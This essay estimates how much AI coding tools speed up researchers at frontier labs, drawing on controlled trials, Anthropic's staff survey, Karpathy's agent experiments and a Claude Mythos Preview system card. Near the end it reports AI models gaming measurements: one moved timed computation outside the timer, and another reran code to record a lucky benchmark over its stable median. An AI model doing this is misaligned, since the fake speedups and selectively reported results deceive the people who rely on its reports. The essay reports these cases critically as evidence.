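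For a lab, the best estimate from this trial is that an experienced engineer working in a colleague's code would have saved about a fifth of her time with the tools of 2024. The earlier arithmetic for the newcomer argument was based on the assumption that AI saves four-fifths of the time on unfamiliar tasks.

### Experienced programmers and a new library

It is easier to test whether unfamiliarity guarantees a large gain when the task involves something the model handles well. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports such a test, a trial that grew out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The trial recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

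The participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of the programmers could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task when asked. AI should help most with tasks like these, which were unfamiliar to the programmers but which the model could solve.

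AI saved very little time. The difference was not significant (p = 0.391), and *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, an online summary of the trial, puts it at about two minutes. The average times Shen and Tamkin give for different styles of AI use imply that people with AI took about 23.5 minutes, so the time ratio was roughly 0.92.

The way people used the assistant is part of the reason. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Of the 25 AI users with viewable recordings, only 16 asked for any code, while 21 asked for explanations. Four participants had the assistant write everything and finished in 19.5 minutes, about a quarter faster than the average programmer without AI. Four others repeatedly asked it to check and debug their code and took 31 minutes. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the differences may come from the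 people as much as from the method.

The time limit also makes the measured saving smaller than the real one. Four of the 26 programmers without AI failed to finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished. If the average counts those four at 35 minutes and each needed another ten, AI saved about three and a half minutes on average instead of two.

A pilot with 20 people suggests another explanation. AI did save a statistically significant amount of time in the pilot (p = 0.033), and 90% of the AI group finished both tasks, compared with 60% of the group without AI. Recordings showed several people without AI struggling with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, where AI saved much less time. The pilot was so small that this difference could be due to chance, but the hints plausibly provided some of the help that people had been getting from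 AI.

The instructions also explained the Trio concepts that each task required and gave examples. With instructions that good, even an unfamiliar task doesn't take very long by hand, so AI can't save much time. A researcher building her first dashboard has plenty of documentation, but she has to find the relevant parts herself. AI should save her more time than it saved the participants here, and an agent would also spare her most of the typing and pasting that a chat window requires.

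### Checking unfamiliar work

Speed only helps if people can tell whether the result is right. After the tasks, Shen and Tamkin quizzed everyone on Trio without letting them use AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67% (p = 0.010), with the widest gap on questions about debugging. That second group had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them what to look for.

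A researcher needs debugging skills to catch an AI's mistakes in a field that isn't her own. For a one-off dashboard, the loss may not matter much. She can see whether the charts look right, she may never use the library again, and if something breaks she can ask AI to fix it. The loss matters more for code that feeds into an experiment, where a mistake may produce a believable but wrong result.

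In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with an agent. They had 54 computer-science students build a browser game based on tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

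The students took a quiz on web programming beforehand. Those who knew more built more accurate websites with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference to accuracy with the agent. In both groups, the more knowledgeable students understood their code better.

The students then had to add a few features using only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did not do much better, despite starting from better websites. Among students whose first versions were equally good, former agent users did worse. The websites were small and new, and a senior researcher might read unfamiliar code more carefully than these students did. But the result shows how someone could deliver a working tool quickly and then have trouble changing it.

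In existing systems, the difficulty may start before anyone writes code. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people modifying code they didn't know, found that AI sped up the writing, but participants still had great difficulty understanding the codebase and working out how to make the change. AI seemed to let people with a medium level of understanding complete tasks that others failed without it. A moderate grasp of the system may be enough to benefit from AI, which is encouraging for senior staff who have had a few weeks to learn it.

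One case from a bank suggests that deep familiarity can be an advantage when working with AI agents. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer with over eight years of experience, four of them in the bank's own systems. Using several agents, the engineer took nine weeks to deliver a product that the bank had planned for four people to build in eighteen weeks. If the bank's estimate is taken at face value, the engineer used an eighth of the planned labor.

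Taken literally, the result overstates AI's effect. There was no control group, the original plan may have been slack, and a lone engineer saves time on coordination with or without AI. Even so, Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute the result largely to the engineer's knowledge of the bank, which helped in writing precise instructions and catching errors. The most common cause of rework was undocumented conventions between older systems. These findings fit the earlier point that the gradient could reverse once AI does most of the work.

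### Newcomers and maintainers on the same tasks

Even a large gain from AI may leave a newcomer slower than a colleague who knows the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) includes a small comparison on METR's own code, in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix the same issues. Differences in skill or motivation may explain some of the gap, but familiarity with the code probably explains much of it.

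Suppose a maintainer can fix a problem by hand in 20 minutes, and METR's ratios hold for a newcomer who also works by hand. The table shows how long the newcomer takes once AI reduces her time.

| Newcomer's time ratio with AI | If she is 5 times as slow by hand | If she is 18 times as slow by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 100 minutes | 360 minutes |
| 0.79 (the Google estimate) | 79 minutes | 284 minutes |
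| 0.5 | 50 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 0.2 | 20 minutes | 72 minutes |

If an agent halves her time, a speed uplift of 2x, she still takes 2.5 to 9 times as long as the maintainer working alone. To match him, she would need an agent that cuts her time to 20% of its unaided length in the better case and about 6% in the worse one.

Any speedup that lab staff report for themselves is hard to interpret, because it may not reflect the time their team spends. Suppose AI cuts the time a researcher needs for a fix from 100 minutes to 50, while the code's maintainer could do it in 20. She can truthfully say that AI made her twice as fast, but if she would have asked him for help before she had AI, the team now spends at least 50 minutes on the fix instead of 20. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, because she doesn't have to wait two days until he is free, and he saves 20 minutes that may be worth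 more than hers. If he needs ten minutes to review her fix, he saves only ten.

Newcomers also get faster with practice, and AI may interfere with that. Suppose a newcomer has to make many similar fixes. By hand, her time falls steadily from 100 minutes for the first fix to 20 for the tenth, then stays at 20. With the agent, she takes 50 minutes every time and learns nothing. Her total time is lower with the agent for up to 13 fixes, and lower by hand for 14 or more. Her speed uplift would stay at 2x, because she would still need 100 minutes to make the next fix without AI. In reality she would learn something with AI too, as Shen and Tamkin's participants did, and once she knew the code she could combine that knowledge with AI.

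METR also found that AI agents did worse on these issues than the maintainers' times would suggest, but about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. This is plausible because agents, like the contractors, are new to the code and lack the maintainers' undocumented knowledge.

The agents in that comparison date from early 2025 or before. METR found that the length of the tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown more than sixfold by October 2026, enough for agents to complete many fixes that take a contractor hours. If an agent can do such a fix alone, the newcomer only has to describe the problem and check the answer, and her time ratio could fall well below 0.2. How far it falls would depend mostly on how quickly she can check unfamiliar code.

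### A weaker case for large gains

The premise of the newcomer argument is that AI greatly speeds up tasks that are unfamiliar to the researcher but well covered by the model's training. The trials give some evidence that familiarity reduces the gain, but little reason to expect a large gain whenever a task is unfamiliar. If half of a researcher's hours go to unfamiliar tasks and AI helps with nothing else, the Google ratio of 0.79 gives an uplift on old tasks of 1.12x and the Trio ratio of 0.92 gives 1.04x, compared with 1.67x in the earlier example.

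Current tools probably speed up work more than either trial suggests. Among METR's returning developers, the time ratio fell by about 31% between early and late 2025. If the ratio for unfamiliar tasks has fallen by the same percentage since the Google trial, it would now be about 0.55, and the same researcher's uplift would be 1.29x. This estimate is a guess, since none of these trials tested agents with experienced professionals working in company code that was new to them.

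The premise that staff can check work outside their own field seems weaker. Shen and Tamkin found that people understood less when they used a chat assistant, and Balepur and colleagues found the same with an agent, although neither group studied lab researchers. The argument is therefore strongest for small tools whose faults are easy to see. It is weakest for a lab's shared infrastructure, where the newcomer can't easily judge the result and may still have to ask the maintainer.

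## How much lab work is unfamiliar: Anthropic's 2025 study of its staff

The newcomer argument also depends on how much of a senior researcher's time goes to unfamiliar tasks. No frontier lab seems to have published that share. The closest substitute is Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own staff, which covers what they used AI for, which tasks they kept for themselves and why. Headcounts and first-hand accounts also give some idea of how well people at labs can know the code they work on.

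### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August 2025 of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's best models at the time of the survey, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, were newer than the models in METR's first trial of open-source developers. METR's second trial began in the same month as the survey.

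On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled what they got done. Merged pull requests per engineer per day also rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. Anthropic treats this as rough support for the 50% estimate, but the comparison had no control group, covered engineers but not researchers, and counted only pull requests.

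The 50% average productivity gain has the usual problems of self-reports, and the survey's design adds others. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* required people to give their names, so some may have overstated the benefits of their employer's product. They chose their productivity gain from a list of bands, the highest of which was "more than 100%". Anthropic doesn't state what number it used for that band, and counting those people at 200% instead of 100% would raise the average by 14 percentage points. About half of the respondents had answered a post on the company's Slack channels, and the rest came from direct messages, which 31% of recipients answered, so keen users of Claude are probably overrepresented.

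If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial (about 1.5), their 50% gain would almost disappear. They may well have judged their speed more accurately, but we can't tell from the survey.

Together, the two averages imply a large effect on the work that involved Claude. If 59% is a share of hours and the rest of the week went on as before, each hour with Claude must have produced about 1.85 times as much as an hour without it, a time ratio of 0.54. The returning developers in METR's second trial had a ratio of 0.82 on their own projects. Anthropic's staff may have done better because more of their work with Claude was unfamiliar, but the gap could also come from over-optimism or from extra tasks that people took on only because Claude made them quick to do.

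The survey can't separate these explanations because Anthropic didn't ask how familiar the work was. It did ask for each person's years of experience and start date at the company. Anthropic could use those answers to compare recent hires with veterans, as Cui and colleagues did at Microsoft, but it has not reported such a comparison.

### Work outside people's specialty

Several findings support the newcomer argument. Every day, 42% of respondents used Claude to understand existing code, and only debugging was a more common daily use, at 55%. Someone who knows a codebase thoroughly has little reason to ask for an explanation of it every day, although even long-serving engineers sometimes have to read code that others wrote.

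The security team relied on this most. Almost half of its Claude Code use (48.9%) was for understanding code, mainly to work out the security implications of different parts of the codebase. People on a security team keep encountering unfamiliar code however long they stay, because their job is to examine code that others wrote.

The interviews contain clearer examples of people working outside their field. A backend engineer, who normally works on the parts of a system that users don't see, built a complex user interface by going back and forth with Claude, and said they couldn't have done it alone in the time available. Another person, who knew little about Git or Linux, said Claude "does a good job covering for my lack of experience" and that most of the infrastructure problems weren't difficult. Both people were doing unfamiliar tasks of a kind that Claude handles well.

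Part of the gain came from not having to wait for other people. One engineer said a process of building, scheduling meetings and revising that used to take a couple of weeks could now fit into a working session of a couple of hours with colleagues. A trial that times individual tasks would miss most of that saving. Staff also took many of their questions to Claude instead of colleagues. One said this had cut their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was "crucial". That 20% presumably includes the undocumented knowledge that Claude doesn't have.

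It is harder to tell how common such work was. The alignment and safety team and the post-training team did more front-end development with Claude Code than any other team, often to visualise their data, but front-end development was the main task in only about 7.5% of their transcripts. The infrastructure team mostly used Claude Code for infrastructure work, its own specialty. Building new features made up 54.6% of the pre-training team's use, much of it to run extra experiments.

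These categories describe the type of task, not how familiar it is to the person doing it. A researcher can be an expert in running experiments and know nothing about the code that schedules them, so the share of unfamiliar work could be higher than 7.5%. Still, the figure suggests that the most striking stories, in which someone produces a working interface without knowing how to build one, come from a small part of the week.

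### Where familiarity made Claude less useful

Other findings from the same study support the expert argument. One employee said the "cold start problem" was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude. They knew a lot about how their team's code worked that Claude would not know by default, and they would just do the task themselves rather than refine a prompt until it contained all of this. Another said they probably wouldn't use Claude for anything that would take them less than ten minutes. A third said that "when it's something I'm familiar with, it's often faster for me to do it".

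All three describe the effect of a fast baseline. Some of the time spent explaining context may be temporary, because a team can write down its conventions once and give them to the model each time. But people often don't know which of their habits need explaining until the model gets something wrong.

Anthropic found the smallest productivity gains in design and planning. Staff did most high-level thinking themselves and kept decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. This matters especially for senior researchers, who presumably spend more time on such decisions than junior colleagues do. But the division of work was already changing in 2025, as design and planning rose from 1.0% of Claude Code use in February to 9.9% in August. These figures are shares of a sample, so they don't show how much the total amount of this work grew.

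Answers about time clustered at opposite ends, with some people reporting that using Claude saved them a lot of time on tasks and others that it added a lot. Those who lost time mostly said they had to debug and clean up Claude's code, or work out what it did because they hadn't written it. One mentioned the times "when I vibe code myself into a corner", meaning they had let the model write code with little supervision until they could no longer easily fix the result.

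Some of the extra time was useful. One person persisted with tasks they would once have given up on, and another tested their work more thoroughly and explored new codebases. Anthropic also asked about time spent on whole categories of work, such as debugging, which is easy to misread as time per task. An engineer who spends 10% less time on debugging but fixes twice as many bugs takes only 45% as long per bug as before. In nearly all categories, people reported a small drop in time and a larger rise in output.

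Anthropic points out that its staff avoided giving Claude the kinds of work that METR blamed for the slowdown, such as tasks that depend on a lot of undocumented context. It suggests that staff may have gained more than METR's developers because they had learned which tasks to delegate. That is plausible, but METR's developers could also choose to work without AI, and they misjudged when it would help.

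### Using Claude inside or outside one's expertise

Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether Claude was better for work they knew or for work they didn't. Some used it in fields close to their own, where it saved them the most implementation time. Others kept to work they knew because they could check the output. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

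Each preference makes sense for some tasks. Suppose AI saves a researcher two hours on an unfamiliar task and 20 minutes on a familiar one. She catches every mistake on familiar tasks but misses some on unfamiliar ones, and each missed mistake takes ten hours to track down later. If she misses one in 5% of unfamiliar tasks, she loses half an hour per task on average, so AI still saves her an hour and a half, far more than on familiar tasks. If she misses one in 20% of them, she loses two hours per task on average, and AI saves her no time.

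Interviewees gave Claude work that was easy to check or where quality mattered little, such as throwaway research code. One used it for tasks they had little context on but expected to be simple. The unfamiliar tasks they delegated were therefore probably easier than unfamiliar work in general, and a ratio measured on them would overstate AI's usefulness for the rest. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, so somebody still had to supervise or check most of it.

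Preferences also changed with practice. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only on routes they didn't know and later even for the daily commute. They had begun by asking Claude for database queries in SQL, which they didn't know, while still writing their own Python. By 2025 they used Claude far more widely. For someone like this, the share of AI use that goes to unfamiliar tasks falls as trust grows, even if the work itself stays the same. Usage records are therefore a poor guide to how people spend their hours.

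### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

On average, respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Readers could easily mistake this for the share of work that was unfamiliar, and Anthropic adds slightly to the confusion by writing that the finding reflects a broader pattern of engineers working outside their core expertise.

Anthropic asked its staff about work that "no one would have done" without Claude. An engineer who adds tests to code she knows well because Claude makes it easy counts towards the 27%, but a researcher who uses Claude to fix a Linux problem blocking her experiment does not, because she would have had to fix it anyway. Staff gave documentation, testing, refactoring, dashboards and exploratory projects as examples of the extra work, and only some of that is unfamiliar. The answers were also imprecise, since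 people chose from bands 20 percentage points wide.

The 27% is more useful for judging value. Multiplying it by the 59% of work that involved Claude gives about 16% of all work. Some of this extra work resembles METR's Cadillac tasks. For example, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", which is what staff called small annoyances they would normally have put off. But the pre-training team's additional experiments may be worth much more than these fixes. Anthropic did not ask how valuable the extra work was.

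### Short tenure and changing code

Tenure indirectly indicates how familiar lab staff can be with their code. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported by Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Even if none of the 940 had left, 82% of the staff would have been there for 21 months or less. All of that 82% would have counted as recent hires under the cutoff that Cui and colleagues used at Microsoft.

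Departures raise that percentage slightly. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the investment firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. If the 940 left at a similar rate, about 86% of the September 2026 staff were recent hires. Tenure at Anthropic is short mainly because the company has grown so fast.

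OpenAI kept a smaller share of its staff, 67% by the same measure, and has also been growing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* cites a March 2026 Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that the company planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000. If it does, at least 44% of its staff at the end of the year will have joined in about the last nine months.

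These headcounts include salespeople and lawyers, and senior researchers may have stayed longer than average. Still, Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody it surveyed in August 2025 could have worked there for five years, the average time that the developers in METR's original study had spent on their projects.

The code can also be hard to know well. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, describes its code in *Reflections on OpenAI* as one giant repository, mostly in Python, with no style guide that applied everywhere. It contained both libraries by engineers with ten years at Google and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. Teams generally made their own technical decisions and often duplicated each other's work. He saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. An engineer who has mastered one of them may have to learn another when she changes teams.

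People did change teams. When the group building OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needed help before its launch, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined the next day. French-Owen also writes that nearly everyone in leadership had a drastically different job than they did two or three years earlier. Long tenure at a lab therefore doesn't guarantee that someone knows their current work well.

His own case resembles that of the senior newcomer. He had founded a company whose software was mostly in Go and TypeScript, and at OpenAI he had to learn to work in a large Python codebase. For the Codex launch, his team had to forecast how much computing capacity the product would need, but he had never seriously benchmarked a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models. OpenAI's specialists already understood this work.

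The same account contains some evidence for the expert side. Codex went from its first line of code to launch in seven weeks, so its developers hadn't known the code for long. But they had just written it, and probably knew it better than most contributors know a ten-year-old project. French-Owen also describes researchers as strongly inclined to work on their own ideas. Someone who spends most of the week on experiments she designed may rarely do unfamiliar work, even if she doesn't know the rest of the repository.

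According to the prospectus figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and the average engineer there contributes 45 times as much per day as in 2024. Authorship may therefore be a less reliable guide to which code staff know well, because nobody can read that much new code as closely as code they typed themselves. Staff in the 2025 study already found it tiring to understand code Claude had written for them, and one said they no longer became an expert in new tools because they relied on AI to explain the tools.

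On this evidence, lab staff probably spend a considerably larger share of their time in code they don't know well than METR's maintainers did, but the evidence doesn't show how large that share is.

### From the share of familiar work to a speedup

A simple formula shows how much the missing number matters. Let w be the share of a researcher's hours that went to familiar work before she had AI. Then:

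overall time ratio = w × familiar ratio + (1 − w) × unfamiliar ratio

For familiar work, the table uses a ratio of either 1.19, from METR's first trial, or 0.82, from the returning developers in its second trial. For unfamiliar work, it assumes a ratio of 0.5. The multiples in brackets are the uplift on old tasks.

| Share of hours on familiar work (w) | Familiar ratio 1.19 | Familiar ratio 0.82 |
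|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.05 (5% more time) | 0.76 (1.32x) |
| 0.5 | 0.85 (1.18x) | 0.66 (1.52x) |
| 0.2 | 0.64 (1.57x) | 0.56 (1.77x) |

With the 1.19 ratio, AI speeds the researcher up only if less than about 72% of her hours are familiar. Above that share, it slows her down. With the 0.82 ratio, AI saves time on both kinds of work, and her speedup is 1.32x in a mostly familiar week and 1.77x in a mostly unfamiliar one.

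The second column probably understates the effect of better tools, since it lowers only the familiar ratio. If the unfamiliar ratio fell by the same percentage, from 0.5 to about 0.34, the speedup would be 1.38x at w = 0.8 and 2.27x at w = 0.2. But the starting ratio of 0.5 may overstate how much AI helps with unfamiliar work. With the Google trial's 0.79 for unfamiliar work and 1.19 for familiar work, the speedup is only 1.15x even at w = 0.2.

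The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters just as much. At w = 0.8, with the unfamiliar ratio still at 0.5, the limits of METR's interval around 0.82 correspond to speedups of 1.68x and 1.03x. This range is wider than the one in the table's last column, so the speedup would remain quite uncertain even if we knew w exactly.

The formula also can't be used to work out w from what Anthropic's staff reported. If a 50% productivity gain means a 1.5x speedup on old tasks, w would be 0.24 with the 1.19 ratio and 0.52 with the 0.82 ratio. The 50% is also self-reported and may include credit for new tasks, which the formula excludes.

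A lab that wanted to measure w would have to record hours rather than count tasks, because a few unfamiliar tasks can take up most of a researcher's week. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take an expert equally long, and only one is unfamiliar to her. If that task takes her five times as long as each of the others, the low end for METR's outside contractors, it fills 36% of her time. If it takes 18 times as long, the high end, it fills 67%.

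In practice she would often have avoided that one task. Before AI, organisations gave unfamiliar work to someone who knew how to do it, and the backend engineer's interface would presumably have gone to a front-end specialist. The engineer would have spent no time on it, so it doesn't count as unfamiliar work in their week before AI, even though such work now appears in accounts of what AI makes possible. If this was common, w was higher than the stories in Anthropic's study suggest. The gain to the company depends on how long the specialist would have taken, including any wait until they were free.

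The formula also assumes that the two ratios apply to everything a researcher does. One was measured on coding tasks and the other, 0.5, is an assumption about such tasks, but a senior researcher's week also includes meetings, reading and supervising others. Hours that AI doesn't affect have a ratio of 1 and pull the overall result toward no change. Running several agents at once has the opposite effect, because the researcher can start other work while she waits. One of Anthropic's researchers had many copies of Claude explore different approaches to the same problem. A ratio that compares doing a single task by hand and with AI doesn't describe that kind of work well.

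Novel work is missing altogether. Suppose half of a senior researcher's hours go to problems that are new to everyone, 30% to familiar work and 20% to unfamiliar work that the model knows. If AI cuts the time for familiar work to 0.82 of what it was and for unfamiliar work to 0.5, but doesn't change the time for novel work, her overall speedup is 1.18x. Without the novel half, it would be 1.45x. The ratio of 1 for novel work is only a placeholder. At 0.8 the overall speedup would be 1.34x, and at 1.2 it would be 1.06x.

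## When the research itself is new: nanochat and tests of research judgment

AI might not help a researcher much when she tries something nobody has done before. She is a newcomer to the work, and newcomers tend to gain the most from AI, but the model has little precedent to draw on either.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, ran into something like this problem when he wrote nanochat. Its code, about 8,000 lines, covers every step of building a small chatbot like ChatGPT. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the work had taken a little over a month. He wrote much of the code himself and let autocomplete finish his lines. He found agents "not net useful" for the core of the project.

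### Unusual code and an unfamiliar language

Karpathy's main complaint was that the models treated his code as if it were more ordinary code. When several chips train a model together, the program has to combine the adjustments each chip computes. Most people use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added error handling he didn't want and called outdated functions.

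He had a better experience using agents with Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to. They helped him rewrite the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, in Rust. He already had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to compare the two. He also let agents write some of the routine, non-critical code that generates a report.

In the interview, Karpathy said that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", which is what people building these models are trying to write. Patel objected that the techniques in nanochat were already in published papers. Karpathy agreed that the models knew the techniques to some extent, but said they couldn't fit them into his code and its assumptions.

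That exchange makes nanochat a weak test of novelty, because the methods were known and only their arrangement was unusual. Karpathy had built the individual steps before and said he already had the whole design in his head. He was more like the engineer with the in-house job scheduler than someone inventing a training method. His account doesn't let us separate the effect of his speed by hand from that of the model's mistakes.

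The Rust example supports the newcomer argument, but only for tasks well suited to AI help. He was unfamiliar with Rust, the model was good at it, and he could easily check the result.

### Karpathy's automated experiments in 2026

Five months later, in March 2026, Karpathy told the No Priors podcast that he probably hadn't typed a line of code since December, according to an unofficial transcript on Versolexis. This almost completely reversed what he had said about agents as programmers.

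He changed his mind about agents as researchers later, and less completely. In early February, according to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), agents still couldn't optimise his code, although another researcher had just reported some success with newer models.

By the start of March, Karpathy had tried running eight agents at once, each with its own GPU. He asked them to remove from nanochat a step that limits how extreme the model's output scores can get, without making the model worse. Sometimes the agents worked independently, and sometimes one acted as a chief scientist and directed the others. Their ideas were poor, and they left out strong baselines and did not control for how long each version trained. One agent reported as a finding that a larger network made better predictions, although a larger network that trains for longer almost always does. *Karpathy's multi-agent research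 org experiment* (Rhodes) quotes his conclusion that agents are "very good at implementing any given well-scoped and described idea" but don't come up with ideas creatively.

Soon afterwards, he ran the experiment that surprised him. He gave one agent 630 lines of training code for a small language model, a single measure of success and a fixed time limit for each attempt. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, those changes cut the training time of a larger but still small model by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours according to Dhaka in *No Priors Podcast*. With 700 attempts, some changes were bound to look good by luck, but the gain on the larger model suggests that most of the improvement was real.

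Karpathy had two decades of experience with such work and thought the code was already well tuned, but the agent found that he had forgotten a setting that keeps certain weights from growing too large. This is a counterexample to the idea that AI has little to offer experts on code they know. The agent helped more by testing many variations than through insight, because few people would try 700 by hand.

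The time limit probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. When every version trains for the same amount of time, a larger network gets through less data, so making the network larger is no longer enough to improve the result. By fixing the training time, Karpathy built in a control that the eight agents had failed to apply themselves.

Most of the changes were also adjustments to known settings. In another run of the same system, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, and the ones Garry's List shows include a smaller batch size, new learning rates and a longer cooldown at the end of training. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that Google and other companies have used for years. He replied that older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Both sides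 may be right, but if labs already automate much of their tuning, agents will add less there than they did for Karpathy, who tuned by hand.

In early February, the record for training nanochat to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was about three hours. It had already fallen to 2.02 hours when the agent started, so most of the improvement came before the two-day run that produced the 11%. Agents may have contributed to the earlier improvement as well.

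All of this is one person's testimony. Karpathy worked independently on a small codebase and didn't measure how long anything would have taken without AI. He described his state of mind in early 2026 as "AI psychosis" and tended to blame failures on his own instructions, which would make it hard for any failure to lower his opinion of the agents. Nanochat had also been public for months by then, so newer models may have been trained on it. His comments in March are still consistent with his eight-agent test. He wanted researchers to contribute ideas and agents to run the experiments, though he also imagined an automated system that would contribute ideas too.

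### An unpublished task with fast feedback

Karpathy's tuning problem had plenty of precedent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, describes a test with less precedent. Outside researchers gave an early version of the model a machine-learning task whose solution they had never published. The model found four of the five key insights, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found two.

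The task's developers considered these genuine insights that required understanding algorithms. Nobody timed a person on the same task, but the testers estimated from a simplified version that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of the four insights, test them and implement them. The result counts against the strong claim that models are useless on problems without precedent, although parts of the solution may have resembled published work.

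The model missed the fifth insight and didn't complete the task. The testers blamed both a lack of time and weak research judgment. The model misjudged the quality of its ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

It could succeed four times despite these faults because the task was unusually easy to verify. According to the testers, the problem had clear boundaries, a clear and fairly quick signal of whether an idea worked, and little dependence on other code, infrastructure or earlier research. In such a setting, an agent can discard bad ideas by testing them, so it doesn't need to recognise them beforehand. The testers also knew that a solution existed, which researchers working on a truly novel problem don't.

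Karpathy's experiment shows how much the speed of feedback matters. His agent made 700 attempts in 48 hours and found one useful change per 35 attempts, or one every 2.4 hours. If each attempt had occupied a large cluster for a day, the same success rate would have produced one every 35 days. A researcher with good enough judgment to succeed one time in five would need only five days. At frontier labs, where the largest experiments are slow and expensive, choosing experiments well can therefore save far more time than coding faster.

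A clear signal can also be misleading. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model had to make code for training a language model run faster. It moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, which made the code look much faster than it was. Anthropic's staff reviewed the best-scoring attempts by hand, which someone has to do even when a computer does the scoring.

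### What Anthropic's staff saw in daily use

Anthropic also asked 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level after three more months of work on the software around the model. The company suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

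A sample of 18 is too small to estimate the share precisely. Even if Anthropic had chosen the people at random, one yes in 18 would be compatible with a true share of about a quarter. Replacing a junior colleague is also a much harder standard than making staff more productive. In a separate poll, technical staff put their productivity gain from the same model at around 4x, so a model can fall well short of a junior colleague and still seem very useful.

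The weaknesses respondents named are more informative. They included managing ambiguous, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, showing research taste and checking results.

Anthropic gives examples of such failures. In one, a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. In another, the model first said that Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, then confidently said that it doesn't. The user had to ask for a simple test before the model found that the interface does accept them. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate shortcomings, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

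During the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

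Anthropic admits that it checked only positive claims, which introduces some selection bias. Checking could reduce the claimed contributions but couldn't reveal ones that nobody had noticed. The company was also deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold in its safety policy, and it relied heavily on one officer's judgment that the model was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Still, Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in reporting large contributions, yet it reported that they were smaller than claimed.

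### Two research questions without a scoreboard

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of open-ended research. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one or more of the paper's authors graded the result as they would a conference submission. The agent had no automatic score to measure its progress.

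One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it started with. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and open web access, and could ask other AI systems to review its drafts.

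The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so even specialists underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

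The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both graders objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and to the writing. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

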